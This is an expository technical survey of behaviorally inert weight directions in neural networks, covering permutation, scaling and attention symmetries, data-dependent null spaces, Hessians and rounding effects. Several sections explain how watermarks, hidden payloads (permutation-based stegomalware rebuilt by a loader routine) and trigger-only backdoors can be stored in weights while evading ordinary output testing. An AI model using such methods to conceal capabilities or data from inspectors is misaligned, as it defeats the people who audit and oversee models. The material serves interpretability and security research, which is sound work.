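# Behaviorally inert directions in neural network weights: what they can hide and what interpretability can find

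## What it means for a weight change to have no effect

A neural network's behavior depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. A behaviorally inert direction is a way of changing the weights that leaves the network's outputs the same, or nearly the same. Such directions are common because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. They matter for security and for interpretability (the study of how networks work inside) because anyone who controls a model's weights can use them to store an ownership mark, a file, or a skill that ordinary testing never brings out. "No effect" can mean several quite different things, and whether an inspector could find what was stored depends a good deal on which meaning applies.

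### Weights, activations and the function they compute

A network computes in layers. A typical layer multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix of weights and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The intermediate numbers are called activations. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. A neuron is one entry of a layer, together with its incoming and outgoing weights.

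A network with two inputs, two neurons and one output is enough to show most of what follows:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 x), \qquad W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = (2,\ 3).$$

For positive inputs this is just $2x_1 + 3x_2$, so the input (1, 2) gives 8.

Language models use a larger design called the transformer, which *Functional Invariants to Watermark Large Transformers* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) describes layer by layer. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector. Attention layers then carry information between token positions. Feed-forward layers, which have much the same form as the toy network, process each position separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received instead of replacing it, and this running vector is called the residual stream. A final matrix converts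 the residual stream into a score for every possible next token.

A network's weights determine the function it computes. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) calls the map from weights to functions the realization map, and the set of all weight settings that yield the same function a fiber. *PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) proves that every member of a fiber has the same error, both on the training sample and on new data. Because two members of a fiber compute the same function, no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

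### Three edits to the toy network

Swapping the two neurons changes the rows of $W_1$ to (0, 1) and (1, 0) and the output weights to (3, 2). The output is the same sum with its terms in the other order. Multiplying the first row by 10 and its output weight by 1/10 also preserves the output, because $\mathrm{ReLU}(cz) = c\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ for any positive $c$ and the two factors cancel. Both edits are symmetries, meaning that in exact arithmetic they leave the output the same for every input.

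Wood and Stringer (2026), in *Permutation-Based Stegomalware in Large Language Models*, give the general argument for swaps. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the neurons, replacing $W_1$ with $PW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2P^{\mathsf T}$ leaves the output unchanged. ReLU acts on each entry separately, so reordering before it gives the same result as reordering after it, and $P^{\mathsf T}$ then undoes the reordering. A layer with $m$ neurons therefore has $m!$ equivalent orderings. Transformers have this kind of symmetry and several others.

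For the third edit, suppose that all the data have $x_1 = x_2$, both positive, and change the first row from (1, 0) to $(1+t, -t)$. On an input $(c, c)$ the neuron computes $(1+t)c - tc = c$, as before, for any $t$. On inputs where $x_1$ and $x_2$ differ, the same edit can change the output.

| Version | Rows of $W_1$ | $W_2$ | Output on (1, 1) | Output on (1, 0) | Output on (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
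| Original | (1, 0), (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| Neurons swapped | (0, 1), (1, 0) | (3, 2) | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| First neuron scaled by 10 | (10, 0), (0, 1) | (0.2, 3) | 5 | 2 | 8 |
| First row edited, $t = 5$ | (6, −5), (0, 1) | (2, 3) | 5 | 12 | 6 |

A tester who has only the usual data cannot distinguish the last version from the original, because the edit moves the weights along a data-dependent null direction. A change along such a direction has no effect on a given set of inputs but may have one on others.

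This can also happen with data less artificial than points on a line. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and colleagues, 2026) considers a layer with $H$ neurons whose outputs must stay fixed on $k$ data points. Any change to one neuron's incoming weights can shift its contribution on each of these points. The outgoing weights of $k$ other neurons can be adjusted to cancel the shifts, provided that those neurons' activations on the $k$ points form an invertible matrix. If the layer takes in $n$ numbers and outputs $m$, this construction gives $(H-k)(m+n)$ free dimensions. It therefore requires more neurons than data points, and each added data point removes $m+n$ dimensions.

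They then trained a system to find such edits in Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, while protecting its outputs on one passage of 16 tokens. The selected weights moved by a median of 0.069%, and the protected outputs drifted about 129 times less than under a random change of similar size. Leaving out the compensating part made the drift 49 times larger. This is good evidence for the mechanism, but one short passage covers very little of the input a deployed model receives. In a small network with smooth (sigmoid) neurons, where the edit moved the affected weights by 12%, the same edit changed the outputs far more on new inputs than on the protected ones.

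*Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* (2022) defines the batch functional dimension as the number of independent weight directions that affect the outputs on a given batch. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) uses "full functional dimension" for the largest such number over all finite sets of inputs. In the toy network, which has six weights, only one direction matters on the data with $x_1 = x_2$, and the other five are inert. Adding inputs of mixed sign raises the count to four. The remaining two directions rescale the two neurons and have no effect on any input. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) reports experiments in which the count may reach its maximum on corrupted or highly random inputs. Such inputs can therefore be a better probe than typical ones, although a random input is still unlikely to be the particular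 one that an adversary chose.

### The behavioral loss and its Hessian

The training loss, a model's average error on its task, is a poor measure of whether a function has changed. A model can get different questions wrong and keep the same score. A flat direction of the training loss, one along which that loss barely changes, may therefore still alter the function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare the changed network with the original instead. Their behavioral loss is the average squared difference between the two networks' outputs on a dataset $\mathcal D$ of $n$ inputs:

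$$L_B(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\lVert f_\theta(x) - f_{\theta^*}(x)\rVert^2,$$

where $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights and $\theta$ for the changed ones. The loss is zero at $\theta^*$ and never negative, so the original weights always sit at a minimum, even if training stopped early. A value of zero means identical outputs on every input in $\mathcal D$, and implies nothing about inputs outside it.

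Close to $\theta^*$ the slope of this loss is zero, and the leading term comes from its matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian $H$. A small step $s$ in direction $v$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac12 s^2 v^{\mathsf T}Hv$. For a squared difference the Hessian has a convenient form,

$$H = \frac{2}{n}\sum_{x\in\mathcal D}\sum_k \nabla f_k(x)\,\nabla f_k(x)^{\mathsf T},$$

with $k$ running over the outputs and $\nabla f_k(x)$ the gradient of output $k$ with respect to the weights. A direction has eigenvalue zero exactly when it is perpendicular to all these gradients, so that no output on the dataset moves to first order.

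Suppose $\mathcal D$ consists of the two inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), and we change the first row of the toy network to $(1+a,\ b)$. For small changes, the behavioral loss is $10(a+b)^2$. Its Hessian has eigenvalues 40 and 0, and the eigenvector for 0 is (1, −1), the direction of the third edit above.

Any free direction must have eigenvalue zero, because a loss that stays at zero along a line has no curvature there. But a direction with eigenvalue zero need not be free, and Bushnaq and colleagues point to higher-order terms as the reason. The scaling symmetry gives an example. Dong and Cheng (2026), in *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, write the scaled versions of a network as a curve through weight space and derive its tangent. In the toy network, the tangent raises the first neuron's incoming weight by 1 for every 2 that it takes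 off the outgoing weight. Moving the weights by $s$ times this tangent changes their product from 2 to $(1+s)(2-2s) = 2-2s^2$, which gives a behavioral loss of $10s^4$. The Hessian is zero in this direction, but the weights would have to follow the curve instead of the straight line to stay exactly inert, and at $s = 1$ on the line the neuron contributes nothing.

Combining two free directions can also change a network's output, even when moving along either one alone does not. If we add a third neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are all zero, changing only the incoming or only the outgoing weights has no effect, but changing both can make the neuron contribute to the output. The Hessian is zero for the combined step too. Dong and Cheng count networks with vanishing or duplicate neurons among the singular points, where a network can have more invisible directions than its symmetries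 account for.

Swaps don't show up in the Hessian, because a swap jumps to a distant point in weight space instead of moving along a direction from the current one. The directions with zero eigenvalues therefore leave out some weight changes that have no effect on behavior, and they also include some that do affect it.

### Small effects, and how small

Apart from their symmetries, trained networks seldom have directions with exactly zero effect, so in practice researchers have to choose a tolerance. Bushnaq and colleagues give the example of a single weight $w$ with loss $c^2w^2 + w^4$, where $c$ is tiny. The quadratic term dominates only while $w$ is smaller than $c$. At larger scales it is negligible, and the direction looks flatter than it is. They don't settle on a cutoff, but suggest choosing one to suit the question, for instance the variation between models trained from different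 random starts.

Averaging the loss over test data can also hide a deliberate change that causes large errors on rare inputs. With $t = 5$, the toy network's output on (1, 0) is off by 10, a squared error of 100. If that input makes up one in a million of the test data, it adds 100/1,000,000, or 0.0001, to the behavioral loss, and a tester with a tolerance of 0.001 would pass the model.

Bushnaq and colleagues consider the worry that weights with no effect on the training data might matter elsewhere. They answer that weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, pushes unused weights toward zero. In the toy network, it would favor $t = -\tfrac12$, giving the row (½, ½), whose output does not depend on the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$. This seems to explain correctly what training leaves behind by accident, but weight decay offers no protection against someone who edits the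 weights after training.

### Rounding, and what else reads the weights

Even the symmetries are exact only without rounding. Computers round intermediate results, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Reproducible LoRA Inference Through Deterministic Split-K Reduction* (2026) gives the example of $10^{30}$, $-10^{30}$ and 1. Adding the first two and then the third gives 1, but adding the last two first gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding. Reordering the neurons of a wide layer also reorders additions, so it can change the output. Scaling can introduce rounding errors too. The 16-bit format bfloat16 cannot represent 0.2 exactly and stores 0.2001953125 instead, so the scaled toy network, with its weights in that format and its arithmetic in higher precision, returns about 2.002 on (1, 0). A factor of 8 would have avoided this error, since computers store powers of two exactly.

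In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Wood and Stringer found that reordered and original versions agreed on the top-ranked next token at about 98.7% of positions in bfloat16. The gap disappeared at higher precision. Outputs can also vary when the weights stay the same, so a small difference in outputs is weak evidence that someone has edited the weights. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the same weights under 12 combinations of graphics chip, chip count and batch size, always taking the top-scoring token. For one 7-billion-weight reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy on a mathematics competition was about 9 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

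A weight change that has no effect on the forward pass, the ordinary computation from input to output, can still affect other processes that use the weights, such as further training. If we train the toy network to output 3 on the input (1, 0), using one step of gradient descent on half the squared error with step size 0.01, the original network's output moves from 2 to about 2.05. The output of the version scaled by 10, which computed the same function before the step, moves from 2 to about 3.00. A program that lists the rows of $W_1$ can also tell the swapped version from the original.

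### What someone might store, and where it has to go

A weight watermark lets an owner prove later where a model came from. It doesn't have to affect any output, so it can be made using exact symmetries. Fernandez and colleagues reorder and rescale the weights differently for each customer, then identify a leaked copy by comparing its weights with the original's. Other watermarks are special responses to chosen inputs, so they require weight changes that affect behavior on at least those inputs.

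A payload is data that the network does not use, such as a program or an image. Exact symmetries can again hide it, as can changes small enough to stay within the tolerance. The toy network's two orderings, for example, could store one bit. Outside software has to read the payload. In the attack that Wood and Stringer describe, a short routine runs when the model loads, works out the order of the neurons and rebuilds the hidden file from that order.

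A capability requires more, because it must eventually change what the model does, and moving along an exactly inert direction cannot add one to the ordinary forward pass. One option is to use a direction that is inert only on the usual inputs. The edit with $t = 5$ is a small backdoor, meaning behavior that appears only on inputs containing a trigger, which here is (1, 0). The other option is for someone to rearrange the weights before running the model. Swapping the rows of $W_1$ while leaving $W_2$ unchanged makes the same six numbers compute $3x_1 + 2x_2$ on positive inputs. If a secret key specifies the rearrangement, the result is a keyed configuration, and the network computes only its original function until the key holder applies the rearrangement.

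## Symmetries that rearrange the weights and keep the function

The neuron swap and the rescaling from the toy network also work in a transformer, and attention layers add symmetries with much more freedom. They all rely on the fact that a change to one weight matrix can often cancel the effect of a change to the matrix before it. Which changes can cancel depends on what the network computes between the two matrices.

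### Neurons in the feed-forward layers

A layer can have the form $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix $g$ satisfies $\sigma(gz) = \rho(g)\,\sigma(z)$ for every $z$, where $\rho(g)$ is also an invertible matrix, then replacing $W_1$ with $gW_1$ and $W_2$ with $W_2\,\rho(g)^{-1}$ leaves the layer's output unchanged. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues derive several of the known feed-forward symmetries from this condition.

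If $\sigma$ acts on each entry separately, any permutation $P$ satisfies the condition with $\rho(P) = P$. This gives the rule from the toy network, $W_1 \to PW_1$ and $W_2 \to W_2P^{\mathsf T}$, and any biases in the first layer move with their neurons. Multiplying entries by positive numbers satisfies the condition for ReLU, and flipping their signs satisfies it for tanh, an S-shaped function, because $\tanh(-z) = -\tanh(z)$.

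Rotating the inputs to a ReLU layer and rotating back afterward generally changes the network's function. For example, applying ReLU directly to (1, −1) gives (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1).

Smooth relatives of ReLU, such as GELU and SiLU, do not have the exact scaling symmetry. Many current models, however, use a gated feed-forward layer, which has a scaling symmetry of its own. Writing token vectors as rows from here on, so that matrices stand to their right, the layer computes

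$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \bigl(\sigma(xW_{\text{gate}}) \odot xW_{\text{up}}\bigr)\,W_{\text{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron owns a column of $W_{\text{gate}}$, a column of $W_{\text{up}}$ and a row of $W_{\text{down}}$, and a permutation has to move all three together. The numbers from $W_{\text{up}}$ pass through no nonlinear function. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, therefore multiplies a neuron's up column by $c$ and divides its down row by $c$, leaving the gate unchanged. TinyLlama has 22 layers of 5,632 gated neurons, so it has 123,904 independent scales of this kind.

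Each layer can have its own neuron permutation. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward networks, called experts. Wood and Stringer prove that we can reorder the experts without changing the model's function if we reorder the router's outputs to match, and the neurons inside each expert have a separate permutation.

### Normalization and the residual stream

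Transformers normalize the residual stream before each attention or feed-forward layer. A common version, RMSNorm, computes

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(z) = \gamma \odot \frac{z}{\sqrt{\tfrac1d\sum_i z_i^2 + \varepsilon}},$$

where $d$ is the width of the residual stream, $\gamma$ is a list of learned gains, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because a linear layer follows, multiplying the $i$-th gain by $\alpha_i$ and dividing the $i$-th row of the next matrix by $\alpha_i$ leaves the result unchanged. Fernandez and colleagues use this symmetry with factors between 0.1 and 10. Every matrix that reads the normalized vector has to compensate, which before an attention layer means the query, key and value matrices together.

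Reordering the coordinates of the residual stream requires changing every layer, since every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Suppose the embedding matrix $E$, which turns tokens into vectors, becomes $EP$, so that every vector $z$ in the stream becomes $zP$. Order has no effect on the root mean square, so normalization still works if $\gamma$ becomes $\gamma P$. Matrices that read from the stream, including the final output matrix, change from $W$ to $P^{\mathsf T}W$, so that $PP^{\mathsf T}$ cancels. Matrices that write to it change from $W$ to $WP$, which puts their results in the new order. A layer with a different $P$ would add its results to the wrong coordinates, so the whole network must use the same permutation. Wood and Stringer prove that the resulting model computes the same function and that the permutation rearranges every weight matrix.

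The same argument extends from permutations to rotations if we first multiply the gains into the matrices that follow and then set them to 1. The division in RMSNorm depends only on the length of $z$, which rotations preserve, so any rotation $R$ can replace $P$. For a stream of width 2,048, as in TinyLlama, the set of rotations has $2048 \times 2047/2$, or about 2.1 million, continuous dimensions.

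Two design choices reduce this freedom. LayerNorm, an older form of normalization, also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) restricts the symmetry to rotations that keep the all-ones vector fixed. Some models use the same matrix for input embeddings and final scores, so absorbing the last set of gains into it would change the embeddings. If those gains are all different, only permutations and sign flips remain.

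### Attention heads

An attention layer runs several heads in parallel. In each head, token $i$ with vector $x_i$ has a query $x_iW_Q$, a key $x_iW_K$ and a value $x_iW_V$. The dot product of one token's query with another's key gives a score. The softmax function turns each token's scores into positive weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to 1, and the head outputs $\sum_j a_{ij}\,x_jW_VW_O$ for token $i$.

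The value and output matrices therefore matter only through their product. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$(W_VG)(G^{-1}W_O) = W_VW_O.$$

The scores likewise depend on the query and key matrices only through $W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}$, and

$$(W_QG)(W_KG^{-\mathsf T})^{\mathsf T} = W_QGG^{-1}W_K^{\mathsf T} = W_QW_K^{\mathsf T}.$$

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* that attention differs from feed-forward layers because it has no entrywise nonlinear function between the paired matrices. They work with rotations, but the equations hold for every invertible $G$. Swapping heads also leaves the function unchanged, because the layer adds up their outputs.

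These symmetries also hold when the layers have biases. *Architecture Before the Formula* (2026) shows that query and key biases transform in the same way as the weights. In ordinary attention without rotary embeddings, the key bias can also take any value without changing the function, because it adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, and adding a shared constant does not change softmax's output.

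**Rotary position embeddings** tell the model how far apart two tokens are by rotating queries and keys. They split a head's coordinates into pairs and rotate each pair at its own speed, which puts a rotation $R_t$, for tokens $t$ positions apart, in the middle of the product:

$$x_i\,W_Q\,R_{j-i}\,W_K^{\mathsf T}\,x_j^{\mathsf T}.$$

To cancel, $G$ must now satisfy $GR_tG^{-1} = R_t$ for every distance $t$. In a head with a single coordinate pair, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 0) have a score of 3 at distance zero and 6 at a distance that turns the key by 90 degrees to (0, 3). Doubling the query's first coordinate and halving the key's leaves the first score at 3 but lowers the second from 6 to 3. Doubling the whole query and halving the whole key preserves both scores, as does rotating both vectors by the same angle.

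Rotary embeddings reduce the symmetry of the query and key matrices to one rotation and one scale for each pair of coordinates. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) proves that this symmetry has as many continuous dimensions as the head has coordinates, provided that every pair rotates at a different speed. If some pairs share a speed, more symmetry remains. Rotary embeddings do not affect the value and output matrices, which keep their full symmetry.

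**Query-key normalization** divides each query and each key by its own length, so rescaling $W_Q$ and $W_K$ independently changes nothing apart from the effect of $\varepsilon$. Beyond this rescaling, $G$ must preserve lengths, which limits it to rotations and reflections, or to a rotation by one angle per coordinate pair if the model also uses rotary embeddings. Some versions multiply the normalized coordinates by learned gains. Unequal gains rule out most of the remaining rotations, but gain can still be shifted between the query and key sides.

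In **grouped-query attention**, several query heads share one key head and one value head, so all the heads in a group must use the same $G$. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes this for the value and output matrices. Swapping heads within a group, or swapping whole groups, still preserves the function.

### Counting the freedom in one head

In a model whose residual stream has width 4,096, the query and key matrices of a head with 128 coordinates together hold $2 \times 4096 \times 128 = 1{,}048{,}576$ weights. If both matrices have full rank, their product has rank 128, and specifying a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix of that rank takes $128 \times (2\times4096 - 128) = 1{,}032{,}192$ numbers. The difference is 16,384, or $128^2$, the number of entries in $G$.

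The value and output matrices contribute another 16,384, for a total of 32,768 inert dimensions among about 2.1 million weights, or one in 64. Rotary embeddings cut the query-key part from 16,384 to 128. If the head also has query-key normalization without gains, the query-key part has 66 inert dimensions, which are 64 angles and two scales.

*Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (Morrow, 2026) reports that the inert share falls from 1/2 for a single full-width head to $1/(2H)$ for $H$ heads. Morrow also counts the query-key freedom in one layer of Llama-2-70B. Grouped-query attention reduces it from 1,048,576 dimensions to 131,072, and applying Morrow's formula for rotary embeddings reduces it to 1,024.

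| Change | Type | Continuous dimensions | What restricts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder feed-forward neurons | Discrete | 0 | Gate, up and down weights must move together |
| Scale a ReLU neuron, or the up and down weights of a gated one | Continuous | 1 per neuron | No exact version for ungated GELU or SiLU |
| Move scale between normalization gains and the next matrices | Continuous | $d$ per normalization layer | All matrices that read the vector must compensate |
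| Reorder the residual stream | Discrete | 0 | One permutation for the whole network |
| Rotate the residual stream after absorbing the gains | Continuous | $d(d-1)/2$, once | LayerNorm; shared input and output embeddings |
| Insert $G$ between value and output | Continuous | $d_v^2$ per head | Grouped-query attention |
| Insert $G$ between query and key | Continuous | $d_k^2$ per head | Rotary embeddings, query-key normalization, grouped-query attention |
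| Reorder heads | Discrete | 0 | Grouped-query attention |

*Here $d_k$ and $d_v$ are the numbers of query-key and value coordinates in a head.*

In *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) combine many of these changes into one group for a complete language model and prove that the group's members preserve the function, up to a relabeling of the vocabulary. They note that the group omits the scaling symmetries, so it is not the largest possible.

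Nobody has a complete list of these symmetries for transformers in general. According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, under certain conditions permutations and sign flips produce every equivalent version of a tanh network. ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries beyond permutation and scaling. For example, a neuron that never becomes active outputs zero for many different settings of its weights.

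Continuous symmetry changes can be easier to spot in a weight file than discrete ones. Reordering neurons, a discrete change, only moves the stored numbers, so a random order would not look odd. A continuous change alters the numbers and may leave unusual values. Kim examined eight public models and found that scale factors between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired projections, so a head whose query matrix is a hundred times larger than its key matrix would look odd.

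Gradient-based methods can also give different results for two equivalent copies of the same model. In one test, Kim took two equivalent copies of a sentiment classifier that made identical predictions and removed from each the 22 heads that a gradient score ranked lowest. The two selections differed in four heads, and accuracy after pruning was 94.84% for one copy and 50.92% for the other.

### How exact the symmetry is in practice

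Wood and Stringer measured the effect of rounding by running original and permuted models on 500 sentences from Wikipedia, with five random permutations per model. They compared the next-token probabilities using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and increases as they differ more. In bfloat16, the original and permuted versions of TinyLlama had an average divergence of about 0.0006 and agreed on the top token 98.7% of the time. For GPT-OSS-20B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI, the figures were about 0.003 and 97%.

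Quantization, which stores weights with fewer bits to save memory, gives a sense of scale. The mildest scheme in the comparison, Q8_0, uses about 8 bits per weight.

| Model | Permuted, worst of five: KL divergence | Top-token agreement | Q8_0: KL divergence | Top-token agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 0.0006 | 98.7% | 0.0021 | 97.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0019 | 98.6% | 0.0010 | 98.4% |
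| Llama 3 8B | 0.0009 | 98.5% | 0.0018 | 97.6% |
| Codestral 22B | 0.0005 | 98.7% | 0.0010 | 98.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0031 | 96.9% | not measured | not measured |

Permutation usually changes a model's outputs less than Q8_0 quantization does. Mistral is an exception when measured by KL divergence, but not by top-token agreement. The coarser Q6_K scheme produced KL divergences of 0.021 for TinyLlama and 0.103 for Mistral, well above those for permutation.

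Codestral is about as large as GPT-OSS-20B but drifts much less, so size alone does not explain the differences. Small rounding differences may contribute by making the router choose another expert, but Wood and Stringer did not isolate this effect. Higher precision nearly removes the drift. In a separate TinyLlama run, the average divergence fell from about $5\times10^{-4}$ in bfloat16 to $6\times10^{-11}$ in 32-bit arithmetic.

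These tests gave both copies the same text at every position. When each copy generates its own text, one different token can change everything after it. If disagreements occurred independently at 1.3% of positions, two copies that always chose the top token would produce the same 100 tokens only about 27% of the time. Equivalent copies can therefore write visibly different answers without either being better.

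Continuous symmetries introduce another source of error, since the computer rounds the altered weights before storing them. On a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, Fernandez and colleagues measured generation distortion of 0.20% for permutations, 0.18% for query-key rotations and 0.24% for scaling. Combining all three raised it to 1.77%. Rotations preserve lengths, but a matrix $G$ that stretches one direction a thousandfold could do more damage, because rounding would erase small contributions next to large ones.

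### Searching for symmetries automatically

The symmetries described so far come from reading a network's equations. Zhao and colleagues (September 2026), who made the small edits to Pythia-1B in the previous section, search for symmetries by training a second network. It takes the current weights and a transformation from a learned family, and returns new weights. Training penalizes any change in the outputs on the protected data. It also requires that applying two transformations in a row have the same effect as applying their product, and it discourages solutions that barely move the weights.

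A related method looks only for changes that are linear in the weights plus a constant. On small networks whose symmetries were already known, it recovered them without being given their number in advance. It found four and eight dimensions of symmetry in two linear networks, and three, six and eight in three ReLU networks. These matched the known symmetries exactly, so the networks had no others of this restricted form.

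Their results with data-dependent edits are more mixed. When the edit changed the first and last layers together and left the middle one fixed, only two of five runs met all the accuracy criteria, both with tanh and with GELU. In the small sigmoid network from the previous section, the error on new inputs was about 2,500 times the error on the protected input.

For the pretrained models, the search covered one neuron and a few others that compensated for it, one for each protected token. There were eight compensating neurons in Pythia-160M and 16 in Pythia-1B. The learned edit changed the protected outputs less than a random edit of similar size did, by a factor of about 3.5 in Pythia-160M and 129 in Pythia-1B. In both models, the learned edit came close to the best that 32-bit arithmetic allowed.

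But calculating the compensating weights directly did slightly better. The relative change in Pythia-1B's outputs was $1.50\times10^{-6}$ with the learned edit and $1.41\times10^{-6}$ with the calculated one. On unrelated text, the change with the learned edit was $2.24\times10^{-5}$, about 15 times as large, though still very small. The search therefore found data-dependent null directions that a formula already gives, and did not find a new symmetry of pretrained transformers that holds for every input.

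The family of edits counted by the formula shrinks as more tokens are protected. For a gated layer with $H$ neurons, $n$ inputs and $m$ outputs, protecting $k$ tokens leaves $(H-k)(m+2n)$ free dimensions, as long as the neurons' activations on those tokens are linearly independent. A TinyLlama layer has 5,632 neurons and about 34.6 million feed-forward weights. Protecting 16 tokens leaves 99.7% of those dimensions free, but protecting 5,632 tokens, a text of a few thousand words, leaves none from this family. Other edits are still possible, because keeping the layer's 2,048 outputs fixed on 5,632 tokens imposes about 11.5 million conditions on its 34.6 million weights, so at least 23 million dimensions still have no first-order effect on that text. The exact scaling of up and down weights leaves the outputs unchanged on a text of any length.

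## Null spaces and flat directions

The edits to Pythia-1B kept the outputs fixed on a short passage chosen in advance. Edits can also keep a network's outputs fixed on its entire training set, because ordinary data seldom use every direction in every layer. How useful the unused directions would be for hiding something depends on how many there are and on what training has already left in them.

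### Three sources of freedom

Take a layer that receives activations $a(x)$ and computes $p(x) = Wa(x)$, where vectors are columns again, as in the toy network. The entries of $p$ are the preactivations, the numbers that go into the next nonlinear function. By the chain rule, the gradient of output $k$ with respect to one weight is a product:

$$\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial W_{ij}} = \frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial p_i}\;a_j(x).$$

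The first factor is an entry of the Jacobian $J(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the preactivations. A small weight change $\Delta W$ therefore moves the outputs by about $J(x)\,\Delta W\,a(x)$. Bushnaq and colleagues derive two ways the weights can change without affecting the outputs from this product, and a third from the nonlinear functions.

If the activations have no component along some direction $v$, so that $v\cdot a(x)=0$ for every input in the dataset, we can add any multiple of $v$ to any row of $W$ without changing the preactivations on that dataset. $W$ has one row for each neuron in the next layer, so each missing activation dimension frees as many weight dimensions as the next layer has neurons. In the toy network, data with $x_1=x_2$ have no component along $v=(1,-1)$, so we can add any multiple of $v$ to either row of $W_1$. In TinyLlama, each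 of a layer's 5,632 feed-forward neurons takes the same 2,048 inputs through a gate column and an up column, so one missing dimension would free 11,264 weight dimensions.

Real activations nearly always vary a little in every direction. The effect of a weight change is then proportional to the typical size of the activations it multiplies. If activations are typically a thousand times smaller along one direction than another, a weight change along the first can be about a thousand times larger and have the same effect on the outputs.

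The Jacobian can also have a null space. If the later layers are insensitive to some combination $u$ of the preactivations, so that $J(x)u=0$ throughout the dataset, we can add a multiple of $u$ to any column of $W$, which gives one free dimension for each of the layer's inputs. The output is guaranteed to stay the same only to first order, because the preactivations do change and the later layers may be nonlinear. In the toy network, $J=(2,3)$ as long as both neurons are active, so we can change the rows of $W_1$ to $(1+3s,\,0)$ and $(-2s,\,1)$. On the input (1, 1), the output stays at 5 until $s=\tfrac12$, when the second neuron shuts off. At $s=1$ the output is 8.

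Neurons that always fire together are the third source. When several ReLU neurons switch on and off on the same inputs, the group outputs zero when off and a linear function of the input when on. We can mix their incoming weights with any invertible matrix that has no negative entries, and undo the mixing in the outgoing weights. For positive inputs, both toy neurons are on, so we can add the second row of $W_1$ to the first, giving (1, 1) and (0, 1), and change the outgoing weights to (2, 1). The output on (1, 2) is still 8, but on (1, −1), where only the first neuron used to fire, it falls from 2 to 0.

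A block of $s$ synchronized neurons has $s^2$ free directions instead of the usual $s$ scalings if their preactivations vary independently. Attention heads can gain free directions in a similar way. If two heads, each with 128 value coordinates, attend to the same tokens throughout the data, one 256 × 256 matrix can mix their values instead of a separate 128 × 128 matrix for each head, which adds 32,768 free dimensions.

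These sources overlap, so adding their counts would count some directions twice. On data with $x_1=x_2$, the toy network has five inert directions. Missing activation dimensions supply two in $W_1$ and one in $W_2$. The Jacobian supplies two in $W_1$, one of which is already counted. Synchronization supplies the fifth, which trades scale between $W_1$ and $W_2$.

Exact synchronization is probably rare in trained networks, but two neurons may differ on only a few inputs. Mixing them raises the loss only slightly on average, and the whole increase comes from those few inputs, which a backdoor could exploit. Bushnaq and colleagues work out the details only for fully connected networks and do not regard their list as complete. They also propose a change of coordinates, the interaction basis, that removes the freedom due to missing activation and Jacobian dimensions.

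### Counting free directions

The rank of the Hessian, its number of nonzero eigenvalues, can understate how many weight directions matter. Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models with redundant parameters, measures volume instead. Let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near $\theta^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of the loss at $\theta^*$. The local learning coefficient is

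$$\lambda = \lim_{\varepsilon\to 0}\ \varepsilon\,\frac{d}{d\varepsilon}\log V(\varepsilon),$$

so that $V$ shrinks roughly like $\varepsilon^\lambda$. A weight with a quadratic effect on the loss has room to move by about $\sqrt\varepsilon$ and contributes ½ to $\lambda$. A free weight contributes nothing. Bushnaq and colleagues define the effective parameter count as $2\lambda$ for the behavioral loss, which equals the Hessian's rank when every weight is either quadratic or free.

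| Loss near the minimum | Weights | Hessian rank | $\lambda$ | Effective parameter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 1 | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| 0 everywhere | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $w^4$ | 1 | 0 | ¼ | ½ |
| $a^2b^2$ | 2 | 0 | ½ | 1 |

The last row describes a tanh neuron whose incoming weight $a$ and outgoing weight $b$ are both zero, like the third neuron added to the toy network earlier. The values of $a$ and $b$ that give zero loss form a cross.

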